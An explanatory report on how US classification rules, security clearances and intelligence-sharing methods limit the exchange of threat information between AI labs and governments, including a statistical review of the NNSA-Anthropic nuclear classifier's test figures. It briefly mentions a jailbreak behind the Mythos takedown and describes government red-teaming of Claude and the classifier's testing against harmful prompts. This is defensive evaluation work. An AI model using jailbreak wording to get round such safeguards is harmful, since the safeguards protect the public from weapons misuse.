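# Classified Threat Intelligence and the Information Gap Between AI Labs and Governments

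## What labs know, what governments know, and what classification is

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop the most capable AI models. They know much more than outsiders about what their models can do and how people misuse them. Governments have information that labs lack about which states, criminal groups and terrorists are trying to cause harm, by what means and against whom. Intelligence agencies call this threat intelligence and keep much of it secret by law. Anyone judging how dangerous a new model is needs information from both labs and governments.

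Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other does not. Labs and governments each know relevant facts that the other does not. Most of the public record on this asymmetry is American and much of the rest is British, so outsiders can mainly study the laws and agencies of those two countries.

The events of June 2026 showed the trouble this can cause. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and offered Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to take both down. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) called the affair a "pickup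 game" in which government and industry lacked shared facts and made up the rules as they went. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, now campaigns for a joint centre where labs and agencies would pool such facts, so she has a stake in this diagnosis.

### The two stocks of knowledge

A lab tests its models for dangerous skills before releasing them, and it chooses how much of the results to publish. After release, it also collects logs of what users typed and what the model produced, and records which accounts it banned and why. A lab's written account of such cases, whether public or confidential, is called a misuse report. Governments have no independent access to most of this information. The US government funded and helped develop many earlier technologies, but CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, described the development of advanced AI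 as "relatively opaque to the government", with the critical information held by private companies.

The government's knowledge is older and more varied. It includes evidence of adversaries' intentions, gathered from intercepted messages, informants and satellites. The government also knows how to design nuclear weapons and, from decades of defensive work, much about chemical and biological ones. Intelligence agencies keep software exploits, which are working methods for breaking into a program through a flaw that its maker may not know about. An exploit is valuable only until the flaw is fixed. Officials call the people, devices and techniques through which the government learned all this "sources and methods."

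Biology shows how labs' knowledge and governments' knowledge complement each other. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. An AI lab can run a test like that on its own, but it has no comparable way to learn whether some group with a laboratory is trying to grow a dangerous pathogen, or at which step the group is stuck. An intelligence agency might know both of those things but not whether an unreleased model could get the group past that step.

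### How the United States classifies information

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people it has approved, because disclosure would damage national security. The American system rests on an order that President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, Executive Order 13526, published as the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). It has three levels. An official marks a document Confidential if its unauthorised release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". (Britain also has three: Official, Secret and Top Secret.)

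Information can carry a US classification marking only if it meets four conditions. An official with classification authority must decide to classify it, and must be able to identify or describe the damage its disclosure could cause. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that bear on national security. It must also be owned by, controlled by, or produced by or for the government.

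The condition about ownership and control matters most for AI labs. If a lab tests its own model at its own expense and without government material, the results are unclassified under this order, however alarming they are. But if the lab is working under a government contract, an employee who produces information that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

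Anyone who summarises or quotes classified material must also carry its markings into the new text, so an assessment that draws on a Secret report will contain Secret passages. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the standard for classification. A leak does not declassify a document, so model training data gathered from the open web may contain text that is still formally classified.

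The White House order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, to spare an agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They must leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether to classify it, and choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about the level. Information stays classified for ten years by default, though an official can set a term of up to twenty-five. The identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer. Outsiders can't easily judge how well officials observe these limits. People with authorised access may challenge a marking directly, but everyone else has to request a declassification review and describe the document well enough for the agency to find it.

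To read classified information, a person needs a clearance, which is the government's finding that it can trust them with secrets up to a stated level; a signed nondisclosure agreement; and a need to know, meaning that their work requires the particular secret. Someone with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to read Top Secret files. For the most sensitive matters, a few senior officials can set up "special access programs," the order's term for one form of what people in the field call compartments. Each program has its own short list of readers, and a Top Secret clearance alone does not get anyone onto it.

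An agency may also need permission to share a secret it holds, if the agency that produced the secret has reserved the right to approve further sharing. In an emergency, an agency head can disclose classified information to people who would not otherwise qualify, in order to meet an imminent threat to life or defend the homeland, but must keep both the information and the number of recipients to a minimum.

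### Restricted Data

Nuclear information has its own classification rules, set by statute rather than by presidential order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* says the category covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes information that the government has since declassified or removed from the category.

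Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains the "born secret" doctrine. Most information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, and the Act makes no exception for private work. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Three years later the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public material. The government sued to stop it, conceding that the underlying science was public but arguing that the danger lay in concepts that nobody had previously set out together. A federal judge, with some apprehension, issued a preliminary injunction against publication. The government dropped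 the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ever ruled on the doctrine.

The Energy Department's regulations make the process look less automatic. Under the rules in the eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, the department may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can do so, in writing, and the department must then announce publicly that it has made such a decision, without giving details. The same rules contain presumptions about what is open and what is secret:

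| Presumed open | Presumed Restricted Data |
|---|---|
| Basic physics, chemistry, engineering and biology | Detailed designs and specifications of nuclear explosives |
| General descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material | Details of the critical steps or components in that production |
| Properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure | Properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where chiefly useful for weapons work |

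A chatbot that explains the theory of uranium enrichment belongs on the left of this table. One that supplies a missing production detail may belong on the right, and a lab without cleared specialists has little means of telling when that happens. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's output could count as Restricted Data even if the model assembled it from public sources. They add that if anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and nuclear secrets are retrievable from them, the weights themselves might be "born secret". If a model runs only on its developer's computers, filters can block dangerous answers, so perhaps only the outputs would count. They are reasoning by analogy from one preliminary order that binds no other court, and they call for clearer federal thresholds.

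Restricted Data covers only nuclear information. If a lab discovers on its own that its model can design a more dangerous virus, neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the 2009 order makes that finding classified.

### Controlled information and unpublished information

Controlled unclassified information is a large body of material below the classified levels. Agencies must handle it with care, but reading it requires no clearance. Obama created the category by a separate order to replace a jumble of agency labels such as "For Official Use Only" and "Law Enforcement Sensitive". It can include business secrets that a company submits to an agency.

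Other documents are unpublished but not classified, such as a lab's internal test report or a government guideline that officials have shown to companies but not to the public. Whoever holds such a document can usually release it without a declassification decision. One policy can involve both kinds of secrecy. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, June 2026) includes both a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of models and a voluntary framework for developers that it does not describe as classified.

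### Why each side holds back

Officials who disclose secrets without authority risk prosecution. They also worry that a disclosure could reveal how the government got the information. Suppose an agency warns a lab that a particular group has been asking about a toxin. If the group hears of the warning, its members could start working out who informed on them or which of their phones is being monitored. CSET, which favours more sharing, accepts that some intelligence is too sensitive to pass on for this reason. Sharing information from allied governments is further restricted because American rules presume that its unauthorised disclosure does damage. Laws against the spread of weapons also limit whom the government may tell about weapons design.

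Labs have commercial, privacy and legal reasons to withhold what they know. CSET notes that companies may resist disclosing advanced capabilities because of competition, and may hesitate to report harm because of their reputations. User logs contain private conversations, mostly from people who have done nothing wrong. Hersman would leave identifiable logs and proprietary information out of any exchange with agencies. She also notes that a lab that finds its model can help with a controlled weapons technology may break export-control law by transmitting the finding, with civil and even criminal penalties, which makes it safer to say nothing. Labs that pool what they know may also face antitrust questions.

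Governments could give labs threat intelligence and specialist weapons knowledge, which the labs could use to decide what to test for and what to block. Labs could share findings about model capabilities and reports of suspicious users, which government analysts could compare with what they know from other sources.

### The agencies and their names

Four government bodies do most of the work at this boundary.

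- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps to secure the government's most sensitive systems.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, looks after the American nuclear stockpile and, as CSET reports, has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.
- CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is the industry's main point of contact in the US government; it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.
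- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests AI models for the British government and has done joint work with CAISI, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses the American centre.

Some of the American names have changed recently. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order applies to official documents other than statutes and borrows its definition from the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The new term therefore covers the same technology. Usage remains mixed. Half of the twelve research projects that the Energy Department announced under the heading of Super Intelligence still had "AI" in their names.

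The Commerce Department founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to its NIST web page, it is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although much of what it has published still has the older abbreviation. The NSA's AI Security Center has become the Super Intelligence Security Center, and the NSA (2026) used the new names of both centres in a press release of 20 October.

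### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Two presidential memoranda have set American policy on AI and national security since 2024, and the later one cancelled the earlier.

- **October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI that calls for a national security memorandum.
- **24 October 2024:** Biden issues National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
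- **January 2025:** Trump returns to office and revokes the 2023 order. NSM-25 stays in force.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **5 June 2026:** Trump signs the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

NSM-25 ran to nearly 40 pages, and CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* described it as by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind up to then. The Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change to NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. That fits most of the new text, much of which concerns getting commercial models to soldiers and analysts quickly. But NSPM-11 also provides for closer partnerships with AI companies and for protecting their models from foreign adversaries,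 and GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) opens with those two aims.

NSM-25 gave NNSA 120 days to work towards rapid testing of AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, with infrastructure that could use Restricted Data and classified threat information. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent instruction. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, due within 90 days of signing, but people without access cannot know whether it includes such an instruction.

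## Clearances for people, buildings and computers

A lab cannot receive classified threat intelligence until the government has cleared both the company and the employee who will hear it. In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency has learned how a group is trying to make a toxin, and it wants an engineer at an AI lab to adjust the lab's safeguards accordingly. The briefing is Top Secret and belongs to a compartment. The lab has never done classified work, and the engineer has never held a clearance.

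Most of the steps follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, the rule for companies that handle classified US information. It has been in force as 32 CFR Part 117 since February 2021. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, applies it to most companies. The day counts in the table are averages for a first Top Secret clearance in industry. DCSA officials gave them to an advisory committee in 2026, and ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reported them.

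| Gate | Rule | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship of the company | § 117.9(a)(10) | Depends on the sponsor |
| Facility clearance | § 117.9 | No published figure |
| Foreign-ownership review | § 117.11 | Part of the facility clearance |
| Opening the engineer's case | § 117.10(d)–(e) | 20 days |
| Background investigation | § 117.10(b) | 97 days |
| Adjudication | § 117.10(a)(2) | 126 days |
| Nondisclosure agreement | § 117.10(g) | Before any access |
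| Admission to the compartment | § 117.10(a)(8) | Up to the agency that controls it |

### Clearing the company

The lab cannot start the process itself. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared company has to sponsor the lab. The sponsor can act before anyone signs a contract, but the lab must need the classified information for a contract or agreement that serves a government purpose, so wanting to know more about its dangerous users is not enough.

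The sponsor's request starts the review for a facility clearance, which is mainly a finding about a company and the people who control it rather than its buildings. The lab must be organised under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats all need clearances, and the last two must be US citizens. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site for cleared workers, adds that an investor with a veto on the board can count as one of the company's key managers. DCSA then decides whether that investor needs a clearance too.

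DCSA says it is "unable to provide a timeline" for the process, but it gives the company 20 days to submit its ownership documents and forms, and 45 days to submit its managers' fingerprints and requests for investigation. DCSA receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete, often because the ownership chart does not show who ultimately controls the company. The queue is short, at 247 pending cases in fiscal 2025, and Jones thinks the schedule depends more on how ready a company's managers are than on the queue.

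Ownership could well be the hardest part for a large AI lab. Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised money from foreign investors, and the government must judge whether any of them has foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The test in § 117.11 (eCFR) is whether a foreign interest has the power to affect the company's management in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. Reviewers consider the size and source of the stake, the espionage record of the country concerned and the sensitivity of the information. If they find FOCI, the lab gets no access until it has dealt with the problem to the government's satisfaction.

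What the lab has to do depends on how much power the foreign investor holds:

- If the investor has no right to a board seat, the board may only need to pass a resolution that names the investor and certifies that it can be kept away from secrets. The board renews the certificate every year.
- If the investor can appoint a director but does not control the company, the lab signs a security control agreement and adds at least one cleared American outsider to its board.
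- If the investor effectively controls the company, it can keep a minority voice on the board under a special security agreement. Access to Top Secret or compartmented information then usually requires a further finding that it serves the national interest. Alternatively, the investor can hand its voting rights to cleared US citizens.

Most outside investors in the big American labs hold minority stakes, so the first two arrangements look the most relevant. Even under a security control agreement, the lab must write a plan for keeping foreign employees and visitors away from information they aren't allowed to see, with separate badges, escorts and work areas where appropriate.

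The reviewers may soon have many more companies to examine. In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending foreign-ownership disclosure to certain unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. It estimates that the threshold would capture about 37,740 entities, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) says DCSA has been adding staff to prepare, but leaves open whether it can handle the influx. A lab seeking its first facility clearance would compete with those companies for the reviewers' time.

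A narrower option is a limited facility clearance, which covers a single contract or circumstance. An agency can request one if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk. This would suit the toxin briefing fairly well, but the agency would have to want the lab's help enough to make the request.

### Clearing the engineer

The lab can ask for the engineer's clearance while its own case is still open, provided the engineer needs access to negotiate or bid for the contract. It must keep such requests to the minimum the work requires, and § 117.10 forbids it to build up "a cache of cleared employees". A lab therefore cannot clear twenty researchers now in case a warning arrives next year.

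The engineer fills in a long government questionnaire, Standard Form 86, and gives fingerprints. Investigators check records and conduct interviews where they see a concern, and some agencies also require a polygraph. Adjudicators then weigh the findings against national guidelines on matters such as foreign relatives, debts and drug use. According to ClearanceJobs, adjudication now takes longer on average than the investigation. The whole process averages 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret.

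Official figures on clearance times are hard to compare. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts DCSA's investigations for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, at 60 days, down from 157. That figure covers only the fastest 90% of cases and leaves out adjudication. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives a government-wide average of 205 days for the complete Top Secret process in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose between fiscal 2022 and 2025. The council reports improvement since then, but it also reports that pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

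All of these averages are long by the standards of AI. The dispute over Mythos and Fable lasted 18 days. If an engineer's clearance case had opened on the day the government forced the models offline and had taken the average 243 days, the engineer would have been cleared around 10 February 2027.

DCSA can grant temporary access in the meantime, normally for no more than a year, if nothing adverse has come up. This may not help with the toxin briefing, because the agency that controls a compartment decides for itself whether to accept a temporary clearance. Someone who already holds a clearance can get access much more easily, since agencies are supposed to accept each other's findings. The council reports that transferring a vetted person within the Department of War takes about two days. That gives labs a strong reason to hire former officials and soldiers.

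Before seeing anything classified, the engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government in front of a witness. An engineer who refuses gets no access, and the lab must report the refusal. The duty of secrecy never expires, even if the engineer leaves the lab. The last step is admission to the compartment, for which the controlling agency decides whether the engineer needs to know this particular secret, explains the special handling rules and usually requires another agreement.

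### Rooms and computers

Once cleared, the engineer can hear the briefing, but not necessarily at the lab. A facility clearance makes a company eligible for access to classified information, but storing it on site requires separate permission, which many cleared companies never seek. Jones cites a GAO finding that about 5,000 facilities, 40% of those in the programme, hold no classified material on site. Compartmented intelligence requires a room that the government has inspected and accredited, called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). A SCIF is built to keep sound and electronic signals from escaping, and visitors leave their phones outside. A lab without a SCIF has to send its engineer to the agency.

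Computers need their own authorisation before anyone may process classified information on them. A lab's ordinary chatbot cannot meet that condition because it runs in commercial data centres connected to the internet, where staff without clearances maintain the machines and may be able to read the logs. If the engineer pasted a sentence from the briefing into the chatbot, the lab would have to open an inquiry at once. If the inquiry confirmed a compromise, the final report to the government would have to identify the person responsible.

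To use its newest model on secret data, an AI lab has to copy the model's weights to authorised computers cut off from the public internet, where cleared people run the model. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* gives the example of Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, which runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its own Venado supercomputer. The practice has since spread. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

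Those installations serve soldiers, analysts and government scientists. They do not automatically give a lab's safety team a place to test a safeguard against secret information, which would need an agency's permission and cleared testers. The models on classified networks can also be older than the public ones. In NSPM-11 the White House told agencies to speed up procurement to close "the capability gap" between what the public and national security staff can use. It also ordered a plan for new high-security computing centres, subject to funding. The memorandum may also slow updates, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

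### Where this breaks in an AI lab

Many AI researchers in the United States are not American citizens, and DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states that non-citizens do not qualify for a clearance. In rare cases the government can give a non-citizen a "limited access authorization", if the person has unusual skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. The authorisation goes no higher than Secret and ends with the project. It also excludes intelligence information and nuclear Restricted Data, which are much of what labs want from the government, so it is almost useless for sharing threat intelligence with a non-citizen, even one who built the lab's biological safeguards.

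The cleared engineer then has to act on the briefing while working with colleagues who did not hear it. Suppose the secret is that the group cannot obtain a particular piece of equipment and has been looking for a substitute. The engineer recommends that the model stop answering a set of questions about common laboratory devices. The rest of the team sees only that the change will annoy thousands of chemists. They cannot ask what the change is for, judge whether a narrower block would do, or check later whether it worked. The manager who must approve it may not have a clearance either. If colleagues know the engineer attended a classified briefing, the recommendation could give away part of the secret.

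Cleared researchers also accept limits on what they publish. The standard agreement for access to compartmented intelligence requires them, for life, to let the government review anything that might draw on that intelligence before they publish it. The courts have enforced such agreements strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take what Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had earned from a book he published without review, even though the government did not argue in the case that the book contained classified information. A researcher whose career depends on papers about dangerous model capabilities might reasonably turn down a briefing on the same subject, because reviewers could find it hard to tell whether an idea came from the laboratory or the briefing.

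Outsiders have little way of knowing how many people at the labs have accepted these terms. OpenAI said in January 2025 that some of its researchers with clearances would advise on safety in its work with the national laboratories, but it did not say how many cleared researchers it had. Labs may say little partly because companies are not allowed to use a facility clearance for advertising, though they can advertise jobs that require a personal one. DCSA counts roughly 984,000 enrolments from industry in its continuous vetting system, which checks cleared people's records automatically, but that total covers all of industry and does not show how many cleared employees any one lab has.

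### The proposed remedies

Anthropic asked the government in 2025 to speed up clearances for people in the AI industry. This would shorten the eight-month wait but would not help researchers who are not citizens. Unless DCSA hires more investigators and adjudicators, moving AI engineers to the front of the queue would also make other applicants wait longer.

NSPM-11 partly meets the request. By 3 October 2026, defence, energy and intelligence officials were to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, and their help may include "assisting with personnel vetting". That may not mean security clearances. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) also proposed giving developers more access to government vetting programmes in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report on protecting labs from theft and attack. Vetting for that purpose helps a lab find spies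 on its staff, but it does not entitle the people who pass to see secrets.

Hersman assumes that clearing lab staff will stay slow and that only a small number of US citizens will ever be cleared. She would have a small core of cleared experts handle most of the exchange. For the most sensitive matters, she would use one-time read-ons, in which an agency gives someone access to a particular secret for a single occasion. She thinks spreading such information widely inside the labs is neither realistic nor appropriate.

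A small core of cleared staff is probably the most practical of these ideas, but it depends on a few people. If two cleared engineers leave, the lab may wait most of a year for replacements, and the ban on keeping a "cache" of cleared employees limits how many extra staff it can clear in advance. A read-on suits a single urgent warning but works less well for a safeguard that engineers must keep adjusting, because they may need to ask later whether the group has changed its methods.

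In a secondment, a lab lends an employee to an agency for a fixed period, or an agency lends one to a lab. Hersman suggests that labs could keep paying the employees they lend, which would get around the gap between government and industry salaries. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, names two other obstacles to recruitment: slow hiring and the rules that make officials sell their investments. Those rules would be a serious obstacle for anyone holding shares in a lab. However, a person still on one lab's payroll might see what rival labs have told the government, so agencies would need firm rules on conflicts of interest.

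A reserve corps would turn such loans into a standing arrangement. Hersman points to a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, for a "National AI Reserve Corps" of experts whom the government would vet in advance and call up as temporary employees. Because these experts would see secrets as government staff, their labs would not need facility clearances or foreign-ownership reviews. But they still could not tell their colleagues what they had learned when they returned to their labs. Mahmood proposes that Congress create a part-time reserve attached to the US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme for engineers.

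NSPM-11 ordered something similar, an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government who would help with national security problems as needed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* interprets this as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently employ all the AI talent it would want in a crisis. The public text of NSPM-11 does not specify how many people the Reserve should have, whether they would hold clearances between assignments, or who would pay them.

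The Reserve does not appear to exist yet. The memorandum gave the federal Office of Personnel Management until 3 October 2026 to "initiate efforts" to establish it, which the office could do without recruiting anyone. There was no public sign of any members by early December. The Tech Force, which the same office runs, is further along. It had brought about 500 engineers into federal agencies by mid-November, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). But it is a two-year programme of work inside government, and it does not give people still employed at a lab access to classified information.

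## How secret knowledge becomes a safeguard engineers can use

Getting security clearances for an AI lab's staff takes most of a year, and the cleared staff cannot tell their colleagues what they have learned. An agency can sometimes avoid both problems by changing the information so that engineers without clearances can act on it. Each method leaves out something the lab would like to know.

### Rewriting the secret

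Some intelligence reports have a tear line. Below it, the author repeats the main message at a lower classification so the agency can pass that part on. The name comes from paper reports, where an official could tear off the bottom of the page and hand it over.

In the hypothetical case of the group making a toxin, the text above the line might describe an intercepted call in which a member complained about a missing piece of equipment. The text below the line might warn only that people seeking toxins are looking for substitutes for certain laboratory devices. If the text below the line is unclassified, the AI lab's whole safety team can read it and start work the same day.

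However, the team would not know how good the evidence was. A warning from a well-placed informant and one based on a rumour might look the same below the line, and the lab would have to decide how many chemists to inconvenience on the agency's word. Leaving out the source also doesn't always protect it. If only three people knew about the missing equipment, the group could infer from the warning that one of the three had talked or was under surveillance. The agency would then have to make the warning vaguer or withhold it.

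Downgrading lowers the classification of the information itself. An official can schedule a document to drop from Top Secret to Secret on a set date, or after an event such as the end of an operation. This works for knowledge that stays useful for years, such as how an old weapons programme disguised its purchases, but it is too slow for an urgent warning. Only people with a clearance can read a Secret document, so most of a lab's staff can't use it until the agency declassifies it. Nuclear Restricted Data has no scheduled declassification date.

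CSET suggests that an agency share its working experience, such as how it runs facilities at different levels of cybersecurity, if it cannot safely share even a rewritten report. That experience could help a lab protect its model weights, though the lab would not learn from it who was trying to steal them.

### Indicator lists and closed tests

An agency can also give a lab a list of warning signs without explaining where they came from. The US Treasury does this for banks, which receive lists of "red flags" for money laundering but not the investigations behind them. A list that draws on many cases is safer to share than a single report, because no single item points to a particular source. The lab still has to keep the list private, since anyone who read it would learn what to avoid typing.

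Another method is to test the model inside government. The lab gives an agency a copy of its model, and cleared experts question it on government computers and compare its answers with what they know from classified work. The agency then gives the lab only its findings. CSET reports that CAISI and the national laboratories have used classified datasets in this way to test models for chemical and biological risks, and it wants them to continue.

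The lab may then have to fix a model without seeing the answers that failed. It might learn that the model is too helpful on one subject, but not which sentence worried the experts or why. The agency has a reason to be vague, because detailed findings can together reveal the secret. The answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one item among about a million. A lab that could keep resubmitting revised models for new scores would learn a little more about the secret each time.

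### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented American case combined a closed test with an indicator list. In April 2024 NNSA, the nuclear stockpile agency, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give people dangerous nuclear information. Its specialists red-teamed the model, deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. Anthropic believed this was the first use of such an advanced model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The pilot later added the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

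After a year of tests, NNSA wrote a list of indicators to separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team receive it. Anthropic has not published the indicators or named the level.

Two Anthropic teams turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. The engineers who built it did not need to know why NNSA had chosen each indicator.

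Anthropic says that checking whether the classifier worked was harder than the technical work. NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they could not simply run the classifier on real conversations and have nuclear weapons experts mark the results.

NNSA and Anthropic got round this with synthetic prompts, which are invented examples of what users might type. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate test cases, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the experts' comments and repeated the cycle.

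### What the test figures imply

Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Anthropic did not publish the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, but its figures are enough to estimate it. (The calculations that follow are not Anthropic's.) Every error was a missed harmful prompt. The misses therefore made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, and dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives a harmful share of about 73%. For a round total of 300 prompts, the results would look roughly like this:

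| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

The claim of no false positives therefore rests on about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 80 of them without a mistake. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test cannot rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 3.7%.

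That range matters because almost everyone who talks to a chatbot about nuclear subjects is harmless. If there were 100,000 harmless conversations and ten harmful ones, a false-positive rate of 3.7% would give reviewers about 3,700 false alarms along with nine or ten real cases, while a rate of 0.01% would give them about ten false alarms. A test with 80 harmless prompts is too small to distinguish between these two rates.

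The detection rate is based on more examples, about 220 harmful prompts, so the true rate for prompts of the same kind is probably between 91% and 97%. The overall accuracy of 96.2% is the least informative of the published numbers because it depends on what share of the test prompts were harmful. If only 1% had been harmful, the same classifier would have scored above 99.9%, and one that never flagged anything would have scored 99%.

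All of these estimates assume that real conversations resemble the invented ones. Anthropic says the synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, but someone trying to build a weapon would have good reason to be unclear. Anthropic also does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts. If its engineers had already used the same prompts to improve the classifier, the figures would overstate its accuracy.

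### What happened with real users

Anthropic began running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It soon produced false positives, which it had not done in the test. Events in the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless because it had more context. A fairly high false-positive rate may therefore be tolerable, provided the second tool does not also dismiss real cases.

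The classifier also caught some deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members did not know it was running. This was a useful blind test, but prompts that testers write to sound dangerous are probably easier to catch than prompts from someone trying to hide their intent. Anthropic concluded that the classifier performed well on real traffic, but it gave no detection or false-positive rate for that traffic and described no case of a real user seeking a weapon.

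Misses are especially hard to measure. To find them, someone would have to read conversations the classifier passed and know what to look for. The people who know most about this are at NNSA and the national laboratories, and the project was designed to keep users' conversations away from them. Anthropic's staff can read flagged conversations but do not know all the reasons behind the indicators. They could easily see that a chat about the news is harmless, but might find it harder to judge a technical discussion with a competent engineer.

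### Did Claude have any secrets to give away?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the exercise was largely for show. According to the institute's summary of her view, Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon is both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

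The best reply is that a model may be able to work out a secret from public material. John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student whose 1976 weapon design the government classified, used only public sources. Zhang and Henderson quote him calling himself a below-average physics student, and a language model is trained on far more physics than he had read. Still, turning a paper design into a bomb takes much more work, and it requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot cannot supply.

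Newer evidence from chemistry and biology weakens the general claim that a model needs secret data to be dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes training data drawn from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic nevertheless judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This evidence applies less to nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant biology is openly published, while governments have guarded bomb design since the 1940s.

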